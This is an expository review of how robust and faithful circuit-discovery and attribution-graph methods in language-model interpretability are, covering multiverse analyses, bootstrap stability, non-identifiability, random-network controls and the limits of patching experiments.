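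Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored Wang and colleagues' circuit with other reasonable settings. Wang and colleagues had replaced each ablated output with its average over prompts that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues also tried using the output from a single altered prompt, ablating edges instead of whole components, and ablating at every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name by more than the whole model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name.

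Even the order of averaging and dividing can change the score. Suppose the model's lead for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Averaging the leads before dividing the circuit's by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gave the lower score on the real data.

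Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test, and they found that seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. Different ablations test different things, so some of the disagreement between results is not error. They showed this on a tiny network compiled from a known program, so they knew which edges it needed. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing its signal with the signal from another prompt changes nothing, so the edge looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys information that the network needs. Three circuit-finding programs that had seemed to make mistakes on such networks all recovered the correct circuit perfectly once their search used the same ablation that defined that circuit.

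### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

Miller and colleagues mostly varied how to score a circuit. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, also varied how to find one and combined the choices with each other. This is a *multiverse analysis*, which runs an analysis under every defensible combination of choices and reports the spread of results. Steegen and colleagues proposed the approach in 2016, and Mahale applies it to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Every setting comes from published work, and Mahale fixed the plan before the main run. The grid combined:

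- seven rules for scoring how much an edge matters;
- seven ways of ablating an edge;
- four kinds of altered prompt to supply the replacement signal, for the five ablation methods that use one;
- four measures of how well a circuit performs;
- three thresholds on that measure;
- two versions of the prompts;
- five random samples of prompts.

This gives 18,480 combinations, or *specifications*. One scoring rule crashed on every run, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced one.

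A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. In the main analysis, the statement gives the part of the model that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements.

Mahale's main result is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs of specifications that lead to different statements. Suppose ten analysts study one model, and five place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle. Ten analysts form 45 pairs, of which 10 agree on "early", 3 on "late" and 1 on "middle". The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

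Across the 7,561 specifications, the flip rate was 73.2%, against a maximum of about 89% with nine possible statements. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the behaviour lies mainly in early layers and is distributed over many components. The next, from 28.5%, was that it lies mainly in late layers and involves few components. No statement reached the 80% support that Mahale had decided beforehand to require for filing, which was the most lenient of three standards.

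The circuits also differed in their edges. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The median across pairs was 4%. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 8% of the edges in each also appear in the other.

Mahale calculated, for each setting, how much disagreement would remain if a standards body fixed that setting for everyone.

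| What everyone holds fixed | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Version of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Kind of altered prompt | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Rule for scoring edges | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Measure of performance | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The choices that most affect the circuit differ from those that most affect the statement. The combination of ablation method and altered prompt explains 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), and the performance measure explains 0.7%. Yet fixing the performance measure reduces disagreement between statements far more than fixing either the ablation method or the altered prompt.

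### How much of the disagreement is about size?

Circuit size results from the seven choices, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges in a model that has 32,491. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, which the counts imply was "early and distributed". The statements about sparse circuits come from much smaller circuits.

Mahale calls the two most common statements contradictory. This seems too strong, because a model could have a few important edges in its late layers and thousands of minor ones mostly in its early layers. The difference in circuit size also limits the measured overlap. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit, their Jaccard index is only 0.1%.

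The fairest figure is therefore 27.1%, which compares circuits of equal size only by which layers dominate. It is still too low for circuits small enough for a person to read, because it includes many pairs from the two largest sizes, which never disagree. Without them, the size-matched flip rate is about 45%, calculated from Mahale's results for each size (where the statements still mention size). At every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagree.

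The discovered circuits did carry information. When Mahale repeated the comparison with random sets of edges, 42.3% of pairs disagreed at equal size, compared with 27.5% for the discovered circuits. With all sizes pooled, the random sets disagreed less often (67.7% compared with 73.2%), but only because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP and so always leads to the same statement.

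This single-author preprint tests one small model on one task. Mahale planned a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The threshold rule also discarded 52.3% of the specifications, unevenly across performance measures. Each measure began with 3,960 specifications, but one kept 3,947 and another kept 877, so a single measure supplies about half of the results. The 73.2% describes this grid, not the probability that two working analysts would disagree, since analysts do not pick their settings evenly from a list. Still, the result shows that reasonable settings can lead to different explanations.

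### Resampling the prompts

The sample of prompts made almost no difference to the statement in Mahale's grid, but Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that it makes a considerable difference to the circuit's edges. They used three standard tasks, including indirect object identification, and three models, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. For each combination of task and model, they used the bootstrap, creating 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and rebuilt the circuit each time.

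| How the researchers changed the data | Mean Jaccard index | Share of inputs where circuit and model differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap from the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at a Jaccard index of 0.56 and about 89% at 0.80. So these circuits were far more alike than Mahale's, where the method changed too. The results for paraphrases are reassuring, although the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts of one task because those prompts were too simple.

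Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of ablating each edge on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. The rest comes from estimation. Exact calculation is too slow for larger models, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, and the standard deviation of those estimates often exceeded their mean. The program then averages these noisy scores and applies a cutoff, so a small change in an edge's average can decide whether the edge is in the circuit.

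Changing the settings altered the circuits more than changing the prompts did. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers built circuits under seven settings and compared each with the median circuit. One setting gave an overlap of 0.086 on a task about comparing years, and another gave 0.071 on indirect object identification. Those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so a few edges could change the overlap a lot. They also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. This is strong evidence that the methods can produce bad circuits without warning, but weaker evidence that good circuits are unstable.

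Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report stability, and they tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index under the bootstrap is at least 0.8. They also distinguish instability caused by noise, which more data or a better estimator could reduce, from instability caused by *non-identifiability*, where several explanations fit equally well however much data researchers collect.

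### When several explanations fit perfectly

Two incompatible explanations that both fit are enough to establish non-identifiability, but counting all the explanations that fit requires a network small enough to check every candidate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for each input whether it is 1 while the other is 0.

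The researchers listed every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour without error. They then counted the ways of assigning logical operations, such as AND and OR, to each circuit's neurons that matched the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. This matters for circuit accounts because testing by intervention is supposed to be stricter than comparing outputs.

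As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, presumably because fewer neurons were idle. The problem might be milder in language models, which learn a very large number of tasks, but the researchers argue that anyone who believes this has to show it.

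They also found many circuits in a larger network they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big for them to list every circuit, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid ones. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, because that circuit can feed into any of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how the ambiguity arises with a much simpler example. In it, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output always equals X. A circuit containing only A, with B set to 0, reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Preferring the smaller circuit does not help choose between them, since both have one node.

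Well-chosen interventions do settle this case. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B would output 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 refutes the circuit with only A in the same way, leaving only the explanation that the network uses both nodes. This works because in this example we know in advance which interventions would separate the candidates. In a large network, those interventions are hard to find.

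Whether non-identifiability matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any explanation that reliably lets them do so, even if others work equally well. But a circuit account is a claim about how the model computes its answer, so an equally good account that describes a different computation is a serious objection to it.

### Could many circuits be one mechanism?

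Low overlap between circuits would be harmless if the circuits all did the same thing. A model may send the same information along several routes, and a program that removes edges one at a time has to keep some route, but which one it keeps may be arbitrary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

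The task was to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt, so after A B C D … A B C the model should output D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and added a mixed condition. For each condition, they ran the search three times on new prompts, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands contained different edges, and the circuits for rare words were larger. From these differences alone, an analyst might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

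Further tests gave no reliable evidence for that conclusion. Edges that the search had found for only one band also improved performance on the others. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Exchanging internal activations between bands did not disrupt the computation. Repeated searches within one band also produced different circuits, which suggests that the search picks one of many equivalent sets of edges. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

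To check that their tests could detect a difference, the researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these networks, they confirmed by direct ablation that the rules relied on different components, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss effects of roughly one or two percentage points of accuracy.

Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of any component in it, instead of only the edges that the search selected. Under that looser test, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher, and the researchers could not have seen that different sets of edges performed the same function.

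Mahale replies that the circuits in the multiverse were not interchangeable. If the circuits shared a mechanism, they should tend to fail on the same prompts. For each pair of circuits, Mahale checked whether they were right and wrong on the same prompts. They agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right fairly often will agree on many prompts by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit gets right barely helps predict which ones another gets right.

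This reply is only partly convincing. The accuracy of Mahale's circuits rises from 51% for the smallest to 95% for the largest, and a third of them have only ten edges. If accuracy means ranking the correct name above the other one, 51% is about chance, and the level of agreement between circuits that perform at chance is uninformative. The larger circuits are a better test. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for them too, although at 95% accuracy it depends on a small number of failures.

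The two studies also differ in that Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the wording of the prompts, whereas Mahale varied the method. Before choosing their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a gradient-based alternative from the family that Mahale used. In their models with more than 160 million parameters, it recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while their chosen method recovered 79% to 99% with circuits of the same size. Both results can therefore be true, because one method that finds working circuits may return many versions of the same mechanism, while a range of methods, some of which find circuits that barely work, may return explanations that really differ. A multiverse limited to circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour would be a fairer test of the point in dispute.

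### Would a random network give the same explanation?

Agreement between settings does not make an explanation true, because a method could reliably find the same kind of pattern in anything. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time, without a correction for the number of tests, found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a control for the same failure in AI research:

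1. Apply the method to the trained network and score the explanation, for example by how well a circuit reproduces the network's outputs.
2. Make copies of the network with random weights, which contain nothing learned from training.
3. Apply the whole method to each copy and score those explanations in the same way.
4. Count the copies whose score is at least as good as the trained network's. If there are r of them out of B copies, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1).

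With 20 random copies and none that scores as well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper demonstrates the control on *probes*, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layers of 100 random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. In a third experiment, the probes had to identify the locations of places, and the final layers of Pythia-160m clearly did better than random layers, so the control can confirm a finding as well as reject one.

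The result for BERT is compatible with its layers containing information about sentiment or grammar. Much of that information is already in each word's representation before the first layer, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. Comparing BERT with a random network instead of with guessing avoids crediting the trained layers with that information.

Applying the control to circuit tracing would take more work. A transcoder trained on the original model would not fit a copy with random weights, so researchers would have to train another one for the copy. The paper suggests less demanding versions, such as randomising one block of the network, but researchers could use these to answer only narrower questions. The control is worth trying because Heap and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found seemingly interpretable features in random networks. They used sparse autoencoders,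 which are closely related to transcoders and reconstruct a model's activations from a few features at a time. The fact that a person can easily name a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned it in training.

### What carries over to attribution graphs

Attribution graphs should be more stable than circuits of heads and edges in some respects. A graph explains one prompt, so there is no sample of prompts to average over, and its edge weights are exact within the local replacement model rather than estimated. It also starts from every active feature. In the example with nodes A and B, a graph would normally show both at first, while a search that deletes edges one by one could drop either.

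Circuit tracing also involves choices that the multiverse did not include. A fixed program wrote Mahale's statements, whereas in circuit tracing a person or a language model groups the features and names them. Results for one prompt may also not hold for another. Miller and colleagues found that even for the much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, the score varied widely between prompts, so a circuit could match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

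Ameisen and colleagues varied the pruning threshold and the type of transcoder, and Birardi and Paulo varied their naming rules. They measured changes in a graph's size, shape and labels, but their results do not show how often the final explanation of the circuit would change.

A transcoder starts training from random weights, so a new seed could produce different features even with the same data and settings. Comparing the resulting graphs is harder than comparing circuits of attention heads, because head 5 in layer 9 is the same object in every analysis, while feature 5,000 in one transcoder has no fixed counterpart in another. A researcher would have to match features by the texts that activate them or by their effects on the model, and the choice of matching rule would be another researcher degree of freedom. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not study features and describe the uniqueness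 of feature-level circuits as an open question. They suggest that features might reduce the ambiguity, since one attention head can do several unrelated jobs.

Comparing the accounts instead of the features avoids the matching problem. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher could check whether each rebuilt graph contains a "Texas" step between the input and the output, and count the results as Mahale did. The researcher could do the same for the 100 two-step questions that Patel and colleagues used. Rebuilding those graphs with other transcoder seeds and sizes, other thresholds and reworded prompts would give a flip rate for circuit accounts. Including questions that the model answers without the intermediate step would also show whether a stable account is correct.

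## Can intervention experiments refute a circuit account?

A circuit account could stay the same under every transcoder, threshold and grouping rule and still be wrong about the original model, because the graphs built with them all describe replacement models. Interventions test the account on the original model, but some interventions in circuit tracing cannot refute it because the response could not have been different.

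### How constrained patching works

The original model contains MLPs, not transcoder features, so suppressing a feature means changing the MLP outputs that the feature helps to reconstruct. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and the analyst has to decide in how many of them to make the change. The main method of Ameisen and colleagues is *constrained patching*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activation a of each feature.
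2. Choose a feature, a range of layers and a *steering factor* M, which multiplies the feature's activation. A factor of 0 removes the feature (an ablation) and a factor of −1 reverses it.
3. For each layer in the range, take the recorded MLP output and add (M − 1) × a × d, where d is the vector that the feature writes to that layer.
4. Run the model onwards from the end of the range. Inside the range, the MLP outputs stay at the values from step 3. After it, the MLPs compute their outputs as usual from the changed residual stream. The attention patterns stay as recorded throughout.
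5. Compare the activations of other features, and the output probabilities, with the original run.

A simpler method would add the change at every layer and let all the MLPs recompute, but this can count the same effect twice. For example, a change at layer 2 may already change the output of the MLP at layer 3, and the analyst would then add the layer 3 change as well. Constrained patching avoids this by fixing the outputs inside the range beforehand.

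The patching range has to stop before the last layer. If it covered every layer, all the MLP outputs would be fixed in advance and the experiment would test nothing about the model's response. Even a moderate range hides some effects. Suppose an analyst patches a layer 1 feature through layers 1 to 5. A feature in layer 3 will react, but most or all of that reaction's effects in layers 4 and 5 will be lost because the MLP outputs there are already fixed.

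*Iterative patching* keeps those effects. The analyst recomputes the features inside the range one layer at a time, lets them take new values, and passes the final state back to the original model. Errors accumulate as activations are repeatedly converted into features and back, which is one reason Ameisen and colleagues prefer the constrained version. Another limit is that the transcoder computes the effects inside the range, so they show how the replacement model responds, when the question is whether the original model responds the same way.

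### Which results follow by construction

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that in constrained patching the direct effect of one feature on another is "nearly forced to be confirmed". Suppose feature A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 onto feature B, so it contributes 1 to B's input, and everything else contributes 0.8. If the analyst flips the sign of A's activation, B's input falls from 1.8 to −0.2 and B switches off.

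If the range ends just before the layer where B reads its input, B is certain to switch off. No MLP can respond before then, attention is frozen, and the weight between A and B is the one that produced the edge in the graph. The experiment therefore repeats the graph's arithmetic, and B would switch off even if the original model used nothing like B. If the range ends a few layers earlier, the MLPs in between can respond and perhaps compensate, so B is only nearly certain to switch off.

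*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the features belong to the transcoder, while researchers measure the effect of changing them on the original model's output. The experiment is therefore informative in its knock-on effects, where the original model's own MLPs have to respond.

Suppose the account also has B exciting a third feature, C. C's input is 1.4, the sum of 0.9 from B (1.8 × 0.5), 0.2 that A writes directly from within the patched layers (2 × 0.1), and 0.3 from elsewhere. When the analyst reverses A, A's direct contribution changes from 0.2 to −0.2, again by construction. If the account is right, B's contribution also vanishes and C's input falls to 0.1. If the original model has no step that corresponds to B, the 0.9 remains and C's input falls only to 1.0.

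C weakens in both cases, so an analyst who predicted only this weakening would count either result as a success, even though the knock-on effect never happened in the second case.

| Result of reversing A | Could it have come out otherwise? |
|---|---|
| B weakens, and the range ends just before B's layer | No |
| B weakens, and the range ends several layers earlier | Yes, if the MLPs in between compensate |
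| C weakens by about as much as A's direct effect on it | Hardly |
| C weakens by much more than A's direct effect on it | Yes |
| The output changes to an answer that the analyst named beforehand | Yes |

This makes one earlier example a weaker test than it looked. On the acronym prompt, the prediction was that suppressing "Digital" would weaken the features for D and leave the features for G unchanged. The single-letter features receive direct edges from the word features, so if the intervention range ends just before the single-letter features, the graph's weights already determine both results. Predicting how much "say DAG" will weaken, or which token the model will write instead, would be riskier.

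### Choices within the test

Even for knock-on effects, the analyst chooses several settings. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering factors "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they use negative multiples of its original activation. When they add a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often use an activation well above its typical level.

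"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" reverses most supernodes on the acronym prompt with a factor of −1. Reversing "say _A", which promotes A as the second letter, had little effect on the output at −1 but did have an effect at −5. The paper explains that this supernode has only one feature, while "say D_" has six, and that it acts on the output through the "say DA_" supernode. This explanation is plausible, but if an effect at either strength counts as confirmation, the account had two chances to be confirmed.

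Large factors also amplify connections that the account leaves out. Suppose A has a weight of 0.02 onto a feature D and supplies 0.04 of D's input of 0.3. Reversing A with a factor of −1 lowers D's input to 0.22. A factor of −5 lowers it to 0.06, a fall of 80%, and the resulting change in D may change the output. A feature's activation is also never negative in a normal run, so a negative factor puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself.

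The analyst usually changes the activation of a whole supernode at once and plots the total activation of each other supernode, so the test cannot show which members matter, or whether some members of the receiving supernode rose while others fell. It also mostly checks the direction of the change rather than its size. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" and say that, ideally, they could predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other.

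Analysts can read too much into the specific answers an intervention produces. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 + 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such patterns.

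Freezing attention patterns during an intervention can make a correct circuit account look wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, three features seem to mark the correct option, and activating them on option C makes the model answer C. But the features affect the answer through attention, and Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing the attention patterns keeps the answer fixed. An analyst who ran the standard test, which freezes these patterns, could wrongly conclude that the features play no part. The standard test also cannot refute an account for omitting an effect that works through attention, because it blocks that effect.

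A failed prediction is hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive features may switch on and dampen the effect of an intervention. The steering factor may also have been too small or the layer range poorly chosen. An analyst who considers such explanations only after failures will keep accounts that a fair test would have rejected.

### What picking the largest effect does

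For each supernode on the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers for the intervention's layer range and reported the one that suppressed the output most. This is reasonable if the aim is to capture as much of the feature's effect as possible, but it also inflates the result.

Suppose that pushing irrelevant features shifts the output token's score by an amount that varies across ranges, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 unit. This variation comes from the arbitrary pushes, not from measurement error, because rerunning the model would give the same numbers. An analyst who fixes one range in advance will find no effect on average, but one who tries ten ranges and reports the largest effect will find about 1.54 units on average, if the effects are independent and normally distributed, even though the features do nothing systematic.

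Real ranges overlap, so their effects are correlated and the inflation is smaller. If every pair of ranges has a correlation of 0.8, the expected maximum is 1.54 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 0.69 units. Inflation of this size hardly matters when an intervention replaces a confident answer with a different one, but it matters when the reported effect is a moderate drop in probability. The inflation is largest for the output, which the analyst used to choose the range, and smaller for the other features.

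A control can measure the inflation instead of guessing at it:

1. Record how many features the supernode has, which layers they sit in, how active they are and how strongly they write.
2. Draw a random set of features that are active on the same prompt, lie outside the labeled supernodes and match the supernode on those properties.
3. Give the random set the same steering factors and the same sweep over layers, and keep its largest effect.
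4. Repeat this for 99 random sets and count how many do at least as well as the real supernode. If three do, the p-value, calculated as in the control with random networks, is 4%.

The third step is the important one. If the best of ten ranges for the supernode were compared with one arbitrary range for the random features, part of the supernode's apparent advantage would come from the search. Birardi and Paulo ran the same search over steering strengths for their random features as for their supernodes, which meets most of this control's requirements.

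The analyst can also use the graph to choose the intervention range beforehand, or to predict how the effect will change with the range. In the acronym graph, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues reasoned that, as the range grows, the effect of suppressing "Analytics" should level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range begins to cover the intermediate features and fix the outputs there. If the "Analytics" features acted directly on the model's output, the effect should keep growing, because a longer range would include more of what they write. The two accounts therefore predict curves of different shapes, which can't be distinguished by peak height alone.

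### How well do the two models agree overall?

The experiments above each test one account. Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks on their methods. On a sample of 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded the relative change in the features downstream. The Spearman rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings. In the examples they plot, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but no influence.

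This is good evidence that the graphs are informative, but part of the agreement comes from the design. The patched range covered the feature's own layer and the next two, a choice the paper calls arbitrary. Any target in or just after those layers receives only the direct effect, which constrained patching nearly guarantees. A separate correlation for more distant targets would be stronger evidence. The comparison also ignores signs, as did the earlier check of influence on the output, so it would miss cases where the graph shows one feature exciting another that it actually suppresses.

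The second check avoids this problem by comparing the internal states of the local replacement model and the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same disturbance in both models, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. They tried three kinds of disturbance: changing an upstream feature, adding the direction that a feature responds to, and adding a random direction.

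One layer after the disturbance, the cosine similarity of the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares directions only, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The error also depends on size. If the replacement model's change is r times as long as the original's and their cosine similarity is c, the error as a share of the original's squared length is

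1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8 and r = 1, this gives 0.4. The reported figures are therefore consistent with a replacement model that predicts changes of about the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction. These figures are averages, and the appendix gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the cosine similarity across layers and perturbations.

Agreement worsens with each further layer. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can go wrong "catastrophically", and more so for larger transcoders. By the formula, predicting no change gives an error of 1. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a predicted change 1.6 times the actual size gives the same error.

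Larger transcoders reconstruct the model's activations better, but the largest ones were slightly less faithful in direction too. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities. Their error was lower one layer later, but in the largest ones it then accumulated slightly faster.

### Are there good reasons to trust the coarse results?

Ameisen and colleagues say this decay seems at odds with the success of many of their individual experiments. They conclude their accounts may be accurate at a very coarse level, with much room for improvement.

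Checking only whether a feature rises or falls has some justification, because the local replacement model predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes diverge because the replacement model keeps the normalisation terms fixed while the original model recalculates them. But predictions of direction also become less accurate further from the intervention. The replacement model is most faithful one layer later, where direct effects nearly guarantee the result, and least faithful many layers later, where many of the indirect effects occur. On the acronym prompt, the path from "Analytics" to the output runs through features in layer 13 or later of an 18-layer model.

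They also hope that broad training data, and the requirement to reproduce every layer's MLP output and not just the final answer, will push the transcoder towards the original mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post from a one-week research sprint, describes a small network where neither condition was enough. The researchers set the network's weights by hand, so they knew its mechanism. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons that detect the possible differences:

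- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both differences are present. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced both layers perfectly. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected whole input combinations and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output, so the two-step computation appeared as one step.

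The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41. If two separate features each write a vector of length 1, their lengths add up to 2. Extending a feature that is already active therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another one later, even if the model itself takes two steps.

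### A false account that passes an intervention test

Constrained patching could confirm the false account of this network. For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, e = g = i = 1, and the transcoder has one active feature, which writes all three values. According to the false account, the model recognises this combination of inputs and gives its answer in a single step.

If the analyst switches this feature off in both layers, i falls from 1 to 0, as the account predicts, but only because the analyst has removed the 1 that the transcoder wrote there. If the analyst switches it off in the first layer only, e and g become 0, and the real second-layer neuron computes ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, so the output falls to 0 again. An analyst who predicted only that suppressing the feature would lower the output would count both results as confirmation.

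The second experiment refutes the account. If the feature wrote the answer directly to the second layer, changing only the first layer should have left i at 1. The analyst would notice this only by working out separate predictions for each range of layers. Sweeping over ranges and reporting the largest effect would hide the refutation, because both ranges give the same drop.

A small hand-built network cannot show how often this happens in language models, but the post gives indirect evidence that it might. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had a similar number throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the output in cross-layer graphs. Some of this shift toward early layers may be legitimate, since cross-layer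 transcoders are designed to merge layers that repeat one another's work.

A commenter on the post argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. Testing their outputs on new inputs would not distinguish them, so only an intervention on the intermediate steps can show which account is right.

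### The same weakness in causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, an earlier test for claims about a model's mechanism, had a similar problem. A hypothesis about a network implies that some parts of the input do not matter, or that certain inputs are interchangeable at some point in the computation. The researcher swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should not hurt the network's average performance.

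*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests of the method on small artificial programs with known mechanisms. It worked well on a program that adds four digits in a certain order: across 24 hypotheses about the order, the loss rose as the hypothesis got more of the computation wrong. Another program sums a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2. Here the method failed to reject the false hypothesis that the program ignores the last number.

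The program's answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis allows the researcher to replace the last number with one from another list. In half of cases the replacement is the same number, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of cases a 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and makes it correct. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

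Looking at each input separately would have exposed the error. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defines the behaviour that a hypothesis must explain as an average over a distribution of inputs, so errors on different inputs can cancel. Similarly, a supernode's total activation can hide opposite changes among its members. More generally, as a commenter on *Practical Pitfalls* explained, false hypotheses can make true predictions. Causal scrubbing tests one demanding prediction of the hypothesis, and passing rules out only the alternatives that would have failed that test.

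### Measuring and training for faithfulness

Some recent work still judges replacement models by their outputs. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1 schnell, an image generator. It replaces all 32 of the generator's MLPs with transcoders, without adding back the errors, and compares the two models' images on 512 prompts. The replacement kept the overall composition and object placement but changed fine details, and the paper concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. This is a demanding test of reconstruction because errors can build up through the model, but the hand-built network above shows that a transcoder can match every output and still miss a step of the computation.

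*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines the usual intervention score for a circuit, which researchers compute after ablating everything outside the circuit. The ablation also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, so a circuit may do well under ablation and less well in the intact model. On four language-model tasks, the circuit that reproduced the intact model's behaviour less well scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of candidates. Choosing at random would be wrong in half of the pairs, so the score is useful, but it will sometimes lead a researcher to pick the worse circuit.

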